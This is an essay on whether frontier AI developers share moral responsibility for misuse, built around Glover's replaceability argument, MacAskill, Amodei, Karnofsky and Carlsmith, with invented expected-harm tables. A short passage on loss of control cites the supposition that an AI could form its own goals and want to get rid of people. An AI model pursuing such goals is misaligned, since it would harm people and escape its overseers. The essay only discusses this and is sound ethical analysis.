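# The moral case against building frontier AI that others will misuse

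## The question and its terms

Frontier AI is the most capable artificial intelligence of its time, currently a small number of large models that companies train to write, program and act on a computer. Its developers can expect that somebody will use it to hurt others. The ethical question is whether they share responsibility for that harm even if they don't want it. Weapons scientists and arms dealers faced the same question long before AI. A common reply, called the replaceability argument, is that refusing to build the technology would be pointless because someone else would build the same thing.

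In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton is a computer scientist whose work on neural networks (mathematical models, loosely patterned on the brain, that learn from data) underlies today's AI systems, and he had just left Google after a decade there. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was troubled by what other people might do with AI, and found it hard to see how anyone could "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things" (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*).

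The classic discussion of the excuse that someone else will do it anyway is a 1975 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (authorised Polish translation, Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). In Glover's example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that if he does not do it, someone else will, and Glover assumes that he is right. People were defending British arms sales to South Africa in much the same way. Glover observed that if the defence is good, it is hard to find a wrong act it would not cover, since somebody will always take the job of hired killer or of gas-chamber overseer at Belsen. Most people who think about those jobs stop taking the argument very seriously. Glover still thought it very hard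 to refute, especially for anyone who believes that consequences should settle what we do.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, divides the excuse into two claims, that it would be better if nobody did this sort of thing and that it makes no difference if I do. Glover's scientist grants the first, and the second is stipulated in the example. An AI developer may well dispute the first, thinking that the system will do more good than harm, and can only guess at the second, because there is no guarantee about the substitute, the person or company that would build the system if this developer refused. Hinton has moved closer to the scientist's admission. In November 2026 he said it could turn out that humans would have been better off never developing AI, according to Booth's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

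Glover distinguished the replaceability argument from a similar excuse that is easily confused with it. An engineer at a large AI company who says "they would have hired someone else" is making the replaceability argument, and so denies having made any difference. If the engineer says "my part in it is tiny" instead, that is the other excuse, because the engineer admits to having made some difference.

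### Four questions

"Is the developer responsible?" can mean at least four things, and people often answer the question in one sense and assume they have answered it in the others.

The question can be whether the act of building the system was wrong, which is fairly judged by what the developer could have known at the time. Suppose a company had good grounds for thinking its model harmless, and a criminal then found a use for it that no one could have foreseen. The result was bad, but it is hard to say that the company chose wrongly. On most views, a company that ignored good evidence of danger did choose wrongly, even if by luck no criminal ever used its model.

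Blame concerns the person. Glover warned against confusing judgments of people with judgments of their decisions, since we can admire the character of someone whose decision we think mistaken, and deciding what to do differs from judging the people who decided. Someone who acts wrongly may also deserve little or no blame because of what they could not know or could not help. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper about AI systems that attack computer networks, culpability ordinarily requires both a reasonable ability to foresee the consequences and enough power to prevent them.

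Most of the argument about AI depends on foresight. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a person's breathing sets off a lethal machine that the person does not know exists. The person causes a death but is not morally liable for it. In the second, someone throws a rock at another person's head, and is responsible even if they decline to think about where the rock will land. The paper places civilian AI developers nearer to the rock-thrower because military use of their systems is foreseeable. They therefore bear some responsibility for that use, at least on the face of it, even if they never wanted it. They may shed that responsibility by taking real steps to make such use less likely.

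Hinton has since made a similar distinction about himself. Sun (2025) reported him saying that "guilty regret" is for someone who knew at the time that the act was wrong, and that he has none because he thought AI would be mainly good when he was doing the work. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported him saying much the same a year earlier, and adding that he wished he had thought about safety sooner.

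This is a different defence from the one he gave in 2023. He said then that somebody else would have done the work, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether he foresaw the risks. "I wasn't aware of the risks" is a claim about what he knew, so it would stand even if nobody else could have done the work. But a developer who starts today, after several years of public warnings from Hinton among others, can hardly plead ignorance of the general danger.

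What a developer owes to victims is a separate question from whether it acted wrongly. A woman who grabs her neighbour's ladder to get a child off a burning roof, and breaks it, has done nothing wrong, but she still owes him a ladder. Similarly, a company might have been right to build its model, and careful in how it did so, and still owe something to the people whom a misuser hurt with it, perhaps money or help in limiting the damage. The replaceability argument does not obviously weaken this obligation much. A rival's model might have served the misuser equally well, but the misuser used this company's model and paid the company for it.

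The last question is whether the developer should stop, and the answer depends only partly on the past. A company that should never have started may now be the one best placed to repair what it released, and a researcher who started blamelessly may learn something that makes it wrong to continue. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he also praised the company's conduct and would do his early research again if he knew only what he knew then. These positions are consistent because they answer different questions. A duty to abstain, meaning a moral requirement not to build or take part in building, can apply both to someone deciding whether to start and to someone deciding whether to continue.

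### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that another person deliberately does with the system, against the developer's wishes. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from December 2024, Hinton said, "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it." His examples included cyberattacks, fake videos meant to corrupt elections and the design of new viruses. He also counted job losses and the widening gap between rich and poor as misuse, which stretches the word too far. Those harms may be serious, but they can happen without anyone choosing them.

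Researchers who study AI risk have mostly used the narrower definition of misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment (a system pursuing aims that its makers did not intend), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people and systems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) likewise keeps "misuse" for the direct misapplication of a system. It also records an objection by the researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe that sorting harms into accident and misuse hides how a technology can create risk by changing people's surroundings and incentives. The objection is fair, because a developer with a clean record on misuse could still bear considerable responsibility for other harms.

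In a loss of control, the system itself does the damage, and it can do so without anyone wanting it to. Hinton described such a case in September 2026, saying that even without a bad actor, an AI might derive goals of its own that lead it to want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The morally important difference is that misuse involves an intervening agent, a person who could have chosen otherwise and who is plainly guilty. The dispute is over whether the developer shares that person's guilt. When a system escapes control, the developer has no such person to blame.

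Aligning an AI system with its user's goals does not prevent misuse, and may make it worse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to pursue goals of its own, but more useful to a user who wants to do something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. A developer who says its system does what people tell it to has therefore responded to concerns about control, but not about misuse.

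By late 2026, frontier models can work as agents, carrying out long software tasks with little supervision, and the same skill lets them look for weak points in other people's networks and attack them. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned again in November that malign actors might use AI to make biological weapons. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that Hinton's fears that month included attacks on financial systems and power supplies. These are warnings, and judging how much harm people have actually done with AI requires the record of incidents.

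### Researchers and companies, weapons and tools

Glover's scientist is one man applying for one post, but *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report on large general-purpose models, points out that teams and whole companies also make the replaceability argument. In the report's version, the company says "if we don't build this, someone else will", and adds that whoever does will probably do it worse. The company therefore claims that its refusal would do harm, whereas the scientist claims only that his would leave things as they are. The company's claim is bolder and needs evidence about a particular rival.

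The likely substitute also differs between researchers and companies. If a researcher turns down a job, the likely substitute is the next applicant, who will work in the same laboratory, for the same managers, on the same product. If a company holds back, the substitute is another company, with its own product, release date and safeguards. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the developer builds and what would have happened otherwise. It may be close to nothing for most individual researchers, and could be large for a leading company, for better or worse. Hinton fits neither description neatly. He spent years in universities and came to Google in 2013, when it bought a company he had built with two of his students.

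Companies also control things that a junior researcher does not, such as who gets access to a model and on what terms. The hardest of these choices to undo is releasing open weights, which means publishing the model's trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall it. Hinton told his Nobel interviewer that he thought such releases were "crazy" because they make it much easier for a bad actor to adapt a large model.

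The two cases also differ in what is being built. A chemical weapon is made to poison people, so someone who works on one cannot call the poisoning a misuse. A frontier model is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful purposes. The New York Times article that carried Hinton's remark also reported industry leaders' hopes for breakthroughs in fields from drug research to education. A developer with such hopes has a justification that Glover's scientist lacks, and may not need the replaceability argument. But far more people can use a tool made for everyone than can use a nerve agent in a government store, and the developer knows almost none of them. Some systems fall between the two, such as AI agents for offensive security. Their makers intend them to attack computer networks, though not for crime, and defenders can use them to test their own networks.

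### Three moral theories

Consequentialists judge an act by its results alone. They would compare what happens if Glover's scientist takes the job with what happens if he turns it down. If the same weapons appear on the same day either way, the weapons give him no reason to refuse. But the comparison has to include everything else that would differ, and Glover thought these other differences often counted against taking the job.

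Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would bring about a better result. They ask whether the scientist may help make such weapons at all, regardless of who else is willing. On this view, another person's willingness to do something wrong does not obviously make it permissible for the scientist to do it. The difficult part is complicity, which means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it or taking part in it. The scientist at least knows what his work is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model contributes to crimes it does not intend, committed by people it has never met. Deontologists disagree about how far a duty not to harm covers such contributions.

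Virtue ethicists ask what an honest, just and careful person would do in the scientist's place, and what taking the job and justifying it to himself this way reveals about his character. They can fault a choice even if the outcome would have been the same without it. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, some consequentialists can hold the maker of an AI model partly responsible if the model could be used maliciously, virtue ethicists can if the maker failed to take due care, and deontologists can if the maker deliberately optimised the model for harm. On that account, only consequentialists could hold a careful company responsible for the misuse of a general-purpose model. That seems too generous to the company, since a deontologist can also object to knowingly giving people the means to do harm.

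## The case for building: others would do it anyway

The replaceability argument is simplest under strict consequentialism. If only results can make an act wrong, and nothing turns out worse because Glover's scientist took the job, then taking it isn't wrong. Pomona College's notes attribute this conclusion to Glover.

The scientist may dislike the research, and even hope that his government closes the laboratory, but still argue that turning the job down would protect nobody and might hurt someone. In Glover's example, the scientist has so little standing among his colleagues that nobody will care what he does. He has a large family, not much money, and almost no chance of finding another job, let alone a useful one in science. Glover allowed that in a case like this the full consequences might not count against taking the job.

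Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought that asking "What if everyone did the same?" fails as a reply to this defence. Asking what would happen if all scientists worked on chemical weapons leaves out the fact on which the defence depends, which is that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The proper question is what would happen if scientists took such work whenever that was true. The world would then have about as many chemical weapons as before.

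Some philosophers have tried to save the test by limiting which facts about other people's behaviour count. Glover objected that following the test could then be disastrous. For example, a country in a nuclear stand-off might reason that it would be best if every country disarmed, then disarm alone and be destroyed. He thought disarming alone would be noble, but that anyone who recommends it is no longer a consequentialist.

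### Doing less harm than a replacement

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill applied similar reasoning to careers, starting with those that do good. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could become a doctor for a charity. If she would save ten lives a week and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves one more life a week. MacAskill concluded that she would usually do more good by earning a high salary elsewhere and giving most of it away, since whoever would otherwise take the high-paying job probably wouldn't donate much.

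MacAskill then asked whether it could be acceptable to earn the high salary in an industry that harms people. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, wherever it comes from, so if she causes no more emissions than the next applicant would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job. The people who receive her donations are better off. He argued that if the world's poorest people understood the choice, they would ask her to take the job.

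An AI developer usually can't say this. If a rival's model had taken this one's place, different criminals would probably have found different uses for it, and some of the victims would have been different people. MacAskill considered this kind of case too. His example is a trader whose wheat speculation hurts different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt. She doesn't intend the harm, which MacAskill thought mattered. He compared a trader who does less harm than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and thought she had a good reason to take the job even if it paid no better than a harmless one. If she does as much harm or more, he thought the good she does with her earnings has to be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 people would not justify causing the deaths of 100 others.

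Applied to AI, this means that a developer can't rely on the substitute's existence alone, and needs either a safer system than the substitute's or very large benefits. The paper's help is also limited because MacAskill was ranking careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, and set aside what anyone is obliged to do. He also excluded careers he called reprehensible, such as contract killing and guarding a concentration camp, though he left the arms industry in. Excluding them avoids Glover's problem of the willing overseer at Belsen, but partly by appealing to moral reasons unrelated to who else would take the job.

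MacAskill's real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A leading AI company, by contrast, tries to make its product more capable than its rivals'. If it does less harm than they do, that must be because of its safeguards and its choice of customers.

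The argument is also worth little unless the person making it knows a good deal about their replacement. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of replaceability, but in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) it advised readers to do a much more detailed analysis before concluding that a job has little impact. It added that people who are a good fit for a job are probably not very replaceable. The argument is therefore a weaker excuse for an outstanding AI researcher than for an average one.

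### The careful developer

If a worse developer would take the place of one that refuses to build, refusing does harm, and a consequentialist may conclude that a careful developer ought to build. Amodei, whose company Anthropic is a leading AI developer, made a similar argument in three essays in 2026.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If these geniuses simply followed instructions, terrorists could use some of them to cause much more destruction than they could alone. A dictator or rogue company that controlled the whole country might use it to dominate the world. In the second case, the developer itself may be the wrongdoer, so who the developer is matters even more than its safeguards. Amodei called humanity's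 passage through this period "inevitable". He wanted companies to take safety measures voluntarily and governments to add limited rules. But he was wary of strong regulation, partly because it could coerce people who doubt the risks and might turn out to be right.

Amodei (2026) was more direct in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thought building too fast was reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to build carefully and succeed commercially, and so get companies to compete on safety.

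The point about authoritarian powers resembles Glover's example of the country that disarms alone. It gives democratic countries a serious reason not to stop all AI development unilaterally, but it gives a single American company a much weaker reason not to stop, because the company most likely to replace it is also American. To justify Anthropic's decision, Amodei also has to argue that Anthropic is safer than its domestic rivals or makes them safer.

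By September Amodei no longer thought that care within each company was enough. He proposed slowing the improvement of AI models, rather than halting it, so that safety work could keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, and countries would coordinate, first among democracies and then globally. He thought a slowdown would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time.

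In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) returned to the question of whether to work on AI at all. He argued that developers can change the odds of disaster, which people used to talk about as fixed, like the odds in a throw of dice. Whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Carefully built systems may also be among the best defences against careless ones. So he asked how to build AI as well as whether to build it. When he helped found Anthropic, his theory was that the company's existence could lower the overall risk.

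This is the right comparison, but showing that careful building is safer than careless building doesn't show that it is safer than not building. For that, Amodei needs a further claim about what would happen without his company. In the same essay he said that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also said that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, so he evidently doesn't think that having rivals would justify building in all circumstances.

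Amodei says Anthropic makes other companies safer through hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". It works best for a company in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

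Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, gave a fuller list of what such a company can do. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he described three ways of reducing risk that he thought depended on, or worked much better from, a competitive position at the frontier:

- A company can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for its competitors to copy. One example is software that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions.
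- It can gain an advantage in recruiting by being responsible, which puts pressure on competitors to become more responsible too, perhaps in ways of their own.
- It can study how its models behave and how people use them, and tell the world what it finds. This could be useful even if no competitor changes anything.

Karnofsky's model for the first of these was a campaign for farm animals. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he co-founded, had paid for campaigners to press food companies to use only cage-free eggs. This achieved far more than he thought campaigns for new laws could have, because the change was cheap for the companies. But the campaigners did not have to produce eggs themselves, so the example shows that companies will adopt cheap improvements under pressure, but not how much of that pressure has to come from a competitor. Karnofsky answers that somebody has to work out which measures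 are both cheap and effective, and that this is easier with the most powerful or most popular models.

He also answered people who think that joining the race is wrong in itself. He agreed that littering is wrong even if one more piece of litter hardly matters, because the world would be better if everyone who thought the same way stopped. He thought AI was different because many of the people building it don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be glad to see a cautious competitor withdraw. He expected that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but thought the overall effect would be bad because the people left would be less careful.

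Both men have a large interest in the conclusion. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he is married to Anthropic's president and is "not exactly a neutral party". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, advised policymakers to consider Amodei's views with "healthy skepticism" for a similar reason. Such an interest is a reason to check the premises against evidence from other people, though it doesn't make the argument bad.

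### When only a rival could justify building

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic, is much less willing than Amodei to rely on the benefits. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that medical, economic and similar benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, for Anthropic or anyone else. Superintelligence here means AI so far beyond human abilities that it could be in a position to disempower humanity. Carlsmith thought the only viable justification for building it was that someone else might do so instead.

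Carlsmith thought that nobody should build superintelligence if nobody else were going to. He thought this was probably true even for a selfish person who cared only about the near future, since such a person would do better to wait a few years while researchers learned how to build it more safely. He also thought some appeals to rivals were bad, such as that of a person who expects others to build it regardless and simply wants to be involved.

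Carlsmith in effect grants what Glover's scientist granted, that it would be better if nobody did this work for now. Amodei doesn't, because he thinks careful development is worthwhile in its own right, so he, unlike Carlsmith, would still have an argument for building a dangerous system even if no rival were going to. Carlsmith was writing mainly about loss of control, where the danger is human extinction, so his judgment about the benefits doesn't automatically apply to misuse of today's models. But his reasoning does apply to any system whose expected harm outweighs its expected benefits.

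Carlsmith's view also implies that if a developer's only justification for building is that rivals would do it anyway, it has a strong reason to want an agreement that would stop them all. Carlsmith supports such an agreement, and thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence with current knowledge. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some developers intend to continue whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out anyway.

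### The replacement sum

A short calculation shows how much the careful developer has to assume. Let M be the expected misuse harm if the developer builds, and M′ the expected misuse harm if the substitute builds instead. Let S be the chance that the substitute builds if the developer refuses. If the developer refuses, the expected harm is S × M′. Building therefore lowers harm only if

S × M′ > M, which is the same as S > M/M′.

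For Glover's scientist, S is 1 and M′ equals M, so the two sides are equal and his choice makes no difference. Amodei's argument requires M′ to be larger than M.

Suppose, with invented figures, that M is 100 and M′ is 120. The threshold is 100/120, or about 0.83. If S, the chance that the substitute builds, is 0.95, refusing leads to an expected harm of 114, so building reduces expected harm by 14. If S is 0.8, refusing leads to an expected harm of 96, so building increases it by 4. The smaller the developer's safety advantage, the more certain it has to be that the substitute will build. If its system would do half as much harm as the substitute's, S only has to be above 0.5, but if it would do 5% less harm, S has to be above 0.95.

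So far the sum leaves out benefits, which are a large part of Amodei's case. Let B be the benefit of the system, measured in the same units as the harm, and suppose for simplicity that the substitute's system would be just as beneficial. It would be a mistake to credit the developer with all of B, because the substitute would probably have provided the same benefit. This is MacAskill's point about the charity doctor. The developer adds only (1 − S) × B, so building is better overall if

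(1 − S) × B + S × M′ > M.

If B is 50 and S is 0.8, building adds 10 in benefits and 4 in harm, a net gain of 6. The table shows the results for three values of S, again with invented figures and M at 100.

| Chance that the substitute builds (S) | Riskier substitute (M′ = 120), harm only | Riskier substitute, with benefits of 50 | Equally careful substitute (M′ = 100), harm only |
|---|---|---|---|
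| 0.95 | saves 14 | gains 16.5 | costs 5 |
| 0.80 | costs 4 | gains 6 | costs 20 |
| 0.50 | costs 40 | costs 15 | costs 50 |

If the substitute would be equally careful, building never lowers the expected harm, and it leaves the harm unchanged only when the substitute is certain to build. Once benefits are counted, building can still be the better choice, but only if B is greater than M, in which case the system would be worth building even if there were no substitute. If B is less than M, building makes things worse at any value of S below 1, though only slightly when S is close to 1. A developer who thinks its system will do more harm than good can therefore justify building it by pointing to a rival only if that rival would be less careful.

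The calculation assumes that either the developer or the substitute will build the system, like two people applying for one job. That suits an individual researcher better than a company, since several AI companies can build at once and most will do so whether or not one more joins. The case for such a company depends on whether it reduces the harm from everyone else's systems by more than the harm its own systems cause. It might do this by winning customers from less careful companies, or by getting them to copy its safeguards, as Karnofsky hopes.

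Suppose that rivals' systems would cause 1,000 units of misuse harm without the company, and that the company's own system causes 100. To reduce harm overall, the company has to cut the rivals' total by more than a tenth. If its example and its competition for customers cut that total by 120, overall harm falls by 20. But if its presence also leads rivals to release models sooner, with less testing, and this adds 30, overall harm rises by 10. These figures are invented too, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Amodei accepts that a leading company both improves others' practices and speeds them up, and believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

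## The consequentialist case for refusing

The replaceability argument covers only the product that would exist either way, such as the weapons or the model. Taking the job has other results too, and a consequentialist has to count them all. Someone can therefore accept that another person would take the job and that only results matter, and still have good reason to refuse.

### What else the choice changes

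Glover called these other results side effects, and thought them a much more promising reply to the weapons scientist than asking what would happen if everyone did the same. One side effect concerns the work the scientist could do instead. The other applicants probably don't choose their jobs by how useful the work is. If he takes the post, one of them goes elsewhere, and there is only a moderate chance that their new work will do much good. If he refuses, he can deliberately look for something useful. The laboratory gets an equally good scientist either way, but the rest of science may be worse off if he accepts.

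Carlsmith faced the same issue when he compared the current AI industry with one without Anthropic. He felt worse about the industry without Anthropic, but warned that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He also worried that the company was already taking too much of the talent in AI safety, some of which might be more useful in governments or non-profits.

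A respected scientist who takes the job also makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues who know him. Whoever takes the job might have this effect, but Glover replied that this overlooks what a refusal on principle can do. If the scientist accepts, the disappointed applicants will probably complain about the shortage of jobs and do nothing to discredit the research. If he refuses on moral grounds, he may slightly improve the moral climate of his profession. Although somebody else will do the work, probably nobody else would have made the protest. He has to give his reasons for the refusal to have this effect. An AI engineer who thinks the work is wrong but tells the recruiter that the salary is too low has no such influence on colleagues.

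Taking a job at an AI company can also mislead people about what the person thinks of the company's work. Carlsmith worried that safety-minded people who join such a company signal more approval than they feel, and he wrote his essay partly to explain what he did and did not endorse. The essay helps with people who read it, but many others will know only that he took the job.

Refusing leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research. Glover thought that a scientist who took the job for subtle utilitarian reasons and campaigned anyway would be ineffective, because people unused to such subtlety would take him for a hypocrite. AI employees face a version of this problem, and it was partly why Hinton left Google. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, but he still expected informal pressure to limit what he said.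 For a company, however, this side effect can favour building, because an industry leader's warnings about its own technology may, Carlsmith suggests, be unusually credible.

The last side effect is what the job does to the person who takes it. Glover imagined a scientist who accepts partly because he needs the money more than the other applicants do, and partly because he plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. He has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. A consequentialist can justify a particular lie much more easily than a job that requires constant lying. Even if he deceives no one outside work, he may feel a disgust with himself that he thinks irrational but can't get rid of, much as an atheist with a strict religious upbringing can feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday morning. Glover thought this mattered for more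 than the scientist's comfort, because people generally need some self-respect to act morally at all.

MacAskill described similar dangers for people who take morally controversial jobs to give their salaries away. They may burn out, or they may absorb their colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggested that they could protect themselves by announcing their intentions publicly or signing a legal deed that obliges them to give. Someone who joins an AI company to make it more careful has a harder problem, since no deed could oblige them to keep objecting. Carlsmith recognizes that his judgment is at risk because the company may be an echo chamber and he has a financial stake in it, and he intends to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave.

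Glover did not think that side effects settle every case. People would notice if someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell refused to take part in something wrong, but the obscure scientist with a large family has no such influence. Side effects can easily decide the question when the weapons will be the same either way. But if a much more dangerous developer would replace a careful one, the side effects of refusing have to outweigh the harm that the careful developer would prevent, and a small improvement in the moral climate may not be enough.

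### Spirals

Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer of them buy it, which reduces confidence further. Spirals can also be helpful, as when each good result for a small political party persuades more people that it has a chance. If refusals to do weapons research worked like this, each would make the next a little easier, and one scientist's refusal could eventually matter far more than his own work would have.

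One objection is that nobody will notice a single refusal, just as no voter would react differently if a party got 8,341,692 votes rather than 8,341,691. Glover answered with an example in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each harms somebody. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, and called this the principle of divisibility. A refusal too small to notice can likewise count as a fraction of whatever effect the spiral has.

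The practical value of this is very uncertain. Nobody knows how many refusals would start a spiral or how fast it would grow, whereas the number of votes a party needs in an election is known. Glover thought that a rational consequentialist should take account of a spiral whenever one is possible, and that other side effects might outweigh it. In AI, refusals could also start a spiral in the wrong direction. If only cautious staff leave a company, the cautious staff who remain have fewer allies and find it harder to stay, and the company may end up more reckless.

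The replaceability argument might spread in this way. Glover considered the objection that his approach would be disastrous if it became popular, since most people calculate badly and tend to favour themselves. Pomona College's notes describe the worry as people rationalising terrible behaviour with specious arguments that it makes no difference. Glover thought people were less foolish than this, and mentioned an anti-litter poster on which every falling scrap of paper protested that it made no difference by itself. He also thought someone could consistently hold a morality that required them to keep some of its conclusions secret. A lone scientist could do that, but an AI company that explains to recruits and governments why it has to build cannot, so it should count the harm done by other people who adopt its excuse.

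### Joining rivals who are already building

So far the developer has been choosing whether to fill a place that somebody else would otherwise fill. Venkatesh, in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, calls such cases pre-emption, where other people act because I don't. Venkatesh separates them from overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for the outcome and other people act whatever I do.

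Venkatesh's example of Chuck Prince shows why the difference matters. Prince ran the American bank Citigroup and, from 2005, expanded its business in securities backed by risky mortgages, after rivals had made large profits from them. If he had held back, the bank might have replaced him with someone who wouldn't. That makes Prince replaceable, but not necessarily Citigroup. Its rivals were already in the market, and the market presumably grew when a huge bank joined them.

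A new AI company is usually in Citigroup's position, since most of its rivals will build frontier AI whether or not it does. Some criminals who use its model would otherwise have used a rival's, so only the additional harm counts against it. But if it causes any, it can no longer say that it makes no difference, only that its part is small, which is a weaker excuse that the bandits might have given.

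Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's model will cause 120 units of misuse harm. A new company's model would add 10, not counting harm that the same people would otherwise have done with the rival's model. Its arrival would also make both companies hurry, adding another 6 and bringing the total to 136. The new company could truthfully say that its model adds less than a tenth of the harm its rival's does, but total harm would still have risen. If the new model had replaced the rival's, such a large safety advantage would have been a very good reason to build it.

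The company therefore has to rely on its influence. If its example makes the rival 20% safer, the rival's harm falls from 120 to 96, and the total is 96 + 10 + 6 = 112. The company breaks even if it makes the rival about 13% safer, which offsets the 16 units of harm the company adds.

| What the developer does | Effect on the rival | Total misuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | None | 120 |
| Builds | None | 136 |
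| Builds | 10% safer | 124 |
| Builds | 20% safer | 112 |
| Stays out and campaigns | 10% safer | 108 |

The last row is the strongest reason to refuse. A campaigner with only half as much influence as the company can still do better, because the campaigner doesn't build another model or add to the race. So a careful company has to show that it influences its rivals considerably more than the same people could from outside.

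It also matters which rivals respond, because the companies most willing to learn from a careful competitor may be those that were doing the least harm. Suppose a fairly careful company causes 20 of the 120 and a careless one causes 100. If only the careful one copies the newcomer and becomes 20% safer, its harm falls by 4, and the total is 132.

Economic theory gives some support to the assumption about racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each new entrant is another rival to beat. In an illustrative scenario, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists lasts about 28 months with two companies, 18 with three and less than 15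 with four. These results assume that adding companies does not by itself add danger at a given speed. When Gan gave each company a fixed danger of its own, adding companies could make each one slow down, but the total risk still rose in every case from one company to five.

The catastrophe in this model is loss of control, so we cannot use it to judge whether 6 is a reasonable figure for misuse. The mechanism could still apply, because a company in a hurry has less time to test its safeguards. The effect of slowing down is less clear, because in Gan's model a company's rivals may respond by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what a company keeps even if it loses. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

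### If others reason the same way

Gan's companies each treat their rivals' choices as fixed, which may be a mistake if the companies think alike. Imagine four companies that dislike the race but stay in it because each expects the other three to stay and take its place if it leaves. If they reason in similar ways from similar facts, they will probably reach the same decision. Each company is then in effect choosing a policy for all four, and should ask which policy would have the best results if they all followed it.

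The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who take each other's choices as given will both betray, but if they know that they think alike, they can expect to make the same choice, which gives them some reason to cooperate. Unlike a spiral, this reasoning doesn't require anyone to notice or admire a refusal. It also depends on what other people are likely to do, unlike the question "what if everyone did it?" Many philosophers reject it because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

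If the argument works, it makes the substitute less likely to build, which can reverse the result of the replacement sum. In the earlier example with a riskier substitute, building reduced harm when the substitute was 95% likely to build but increased it at 80%. A developer whose most likely substitute shares its doubts should therefore be careful about assuming a figure near 95%.

Carlsmith replies that some developers seem intent on continuing whatever anyone else does, which is the reason he gave for not wanting Anthropic to shut down on its own. These developers don't reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't infer much about their choices from its own, and it can't choose a policy on their behalf.

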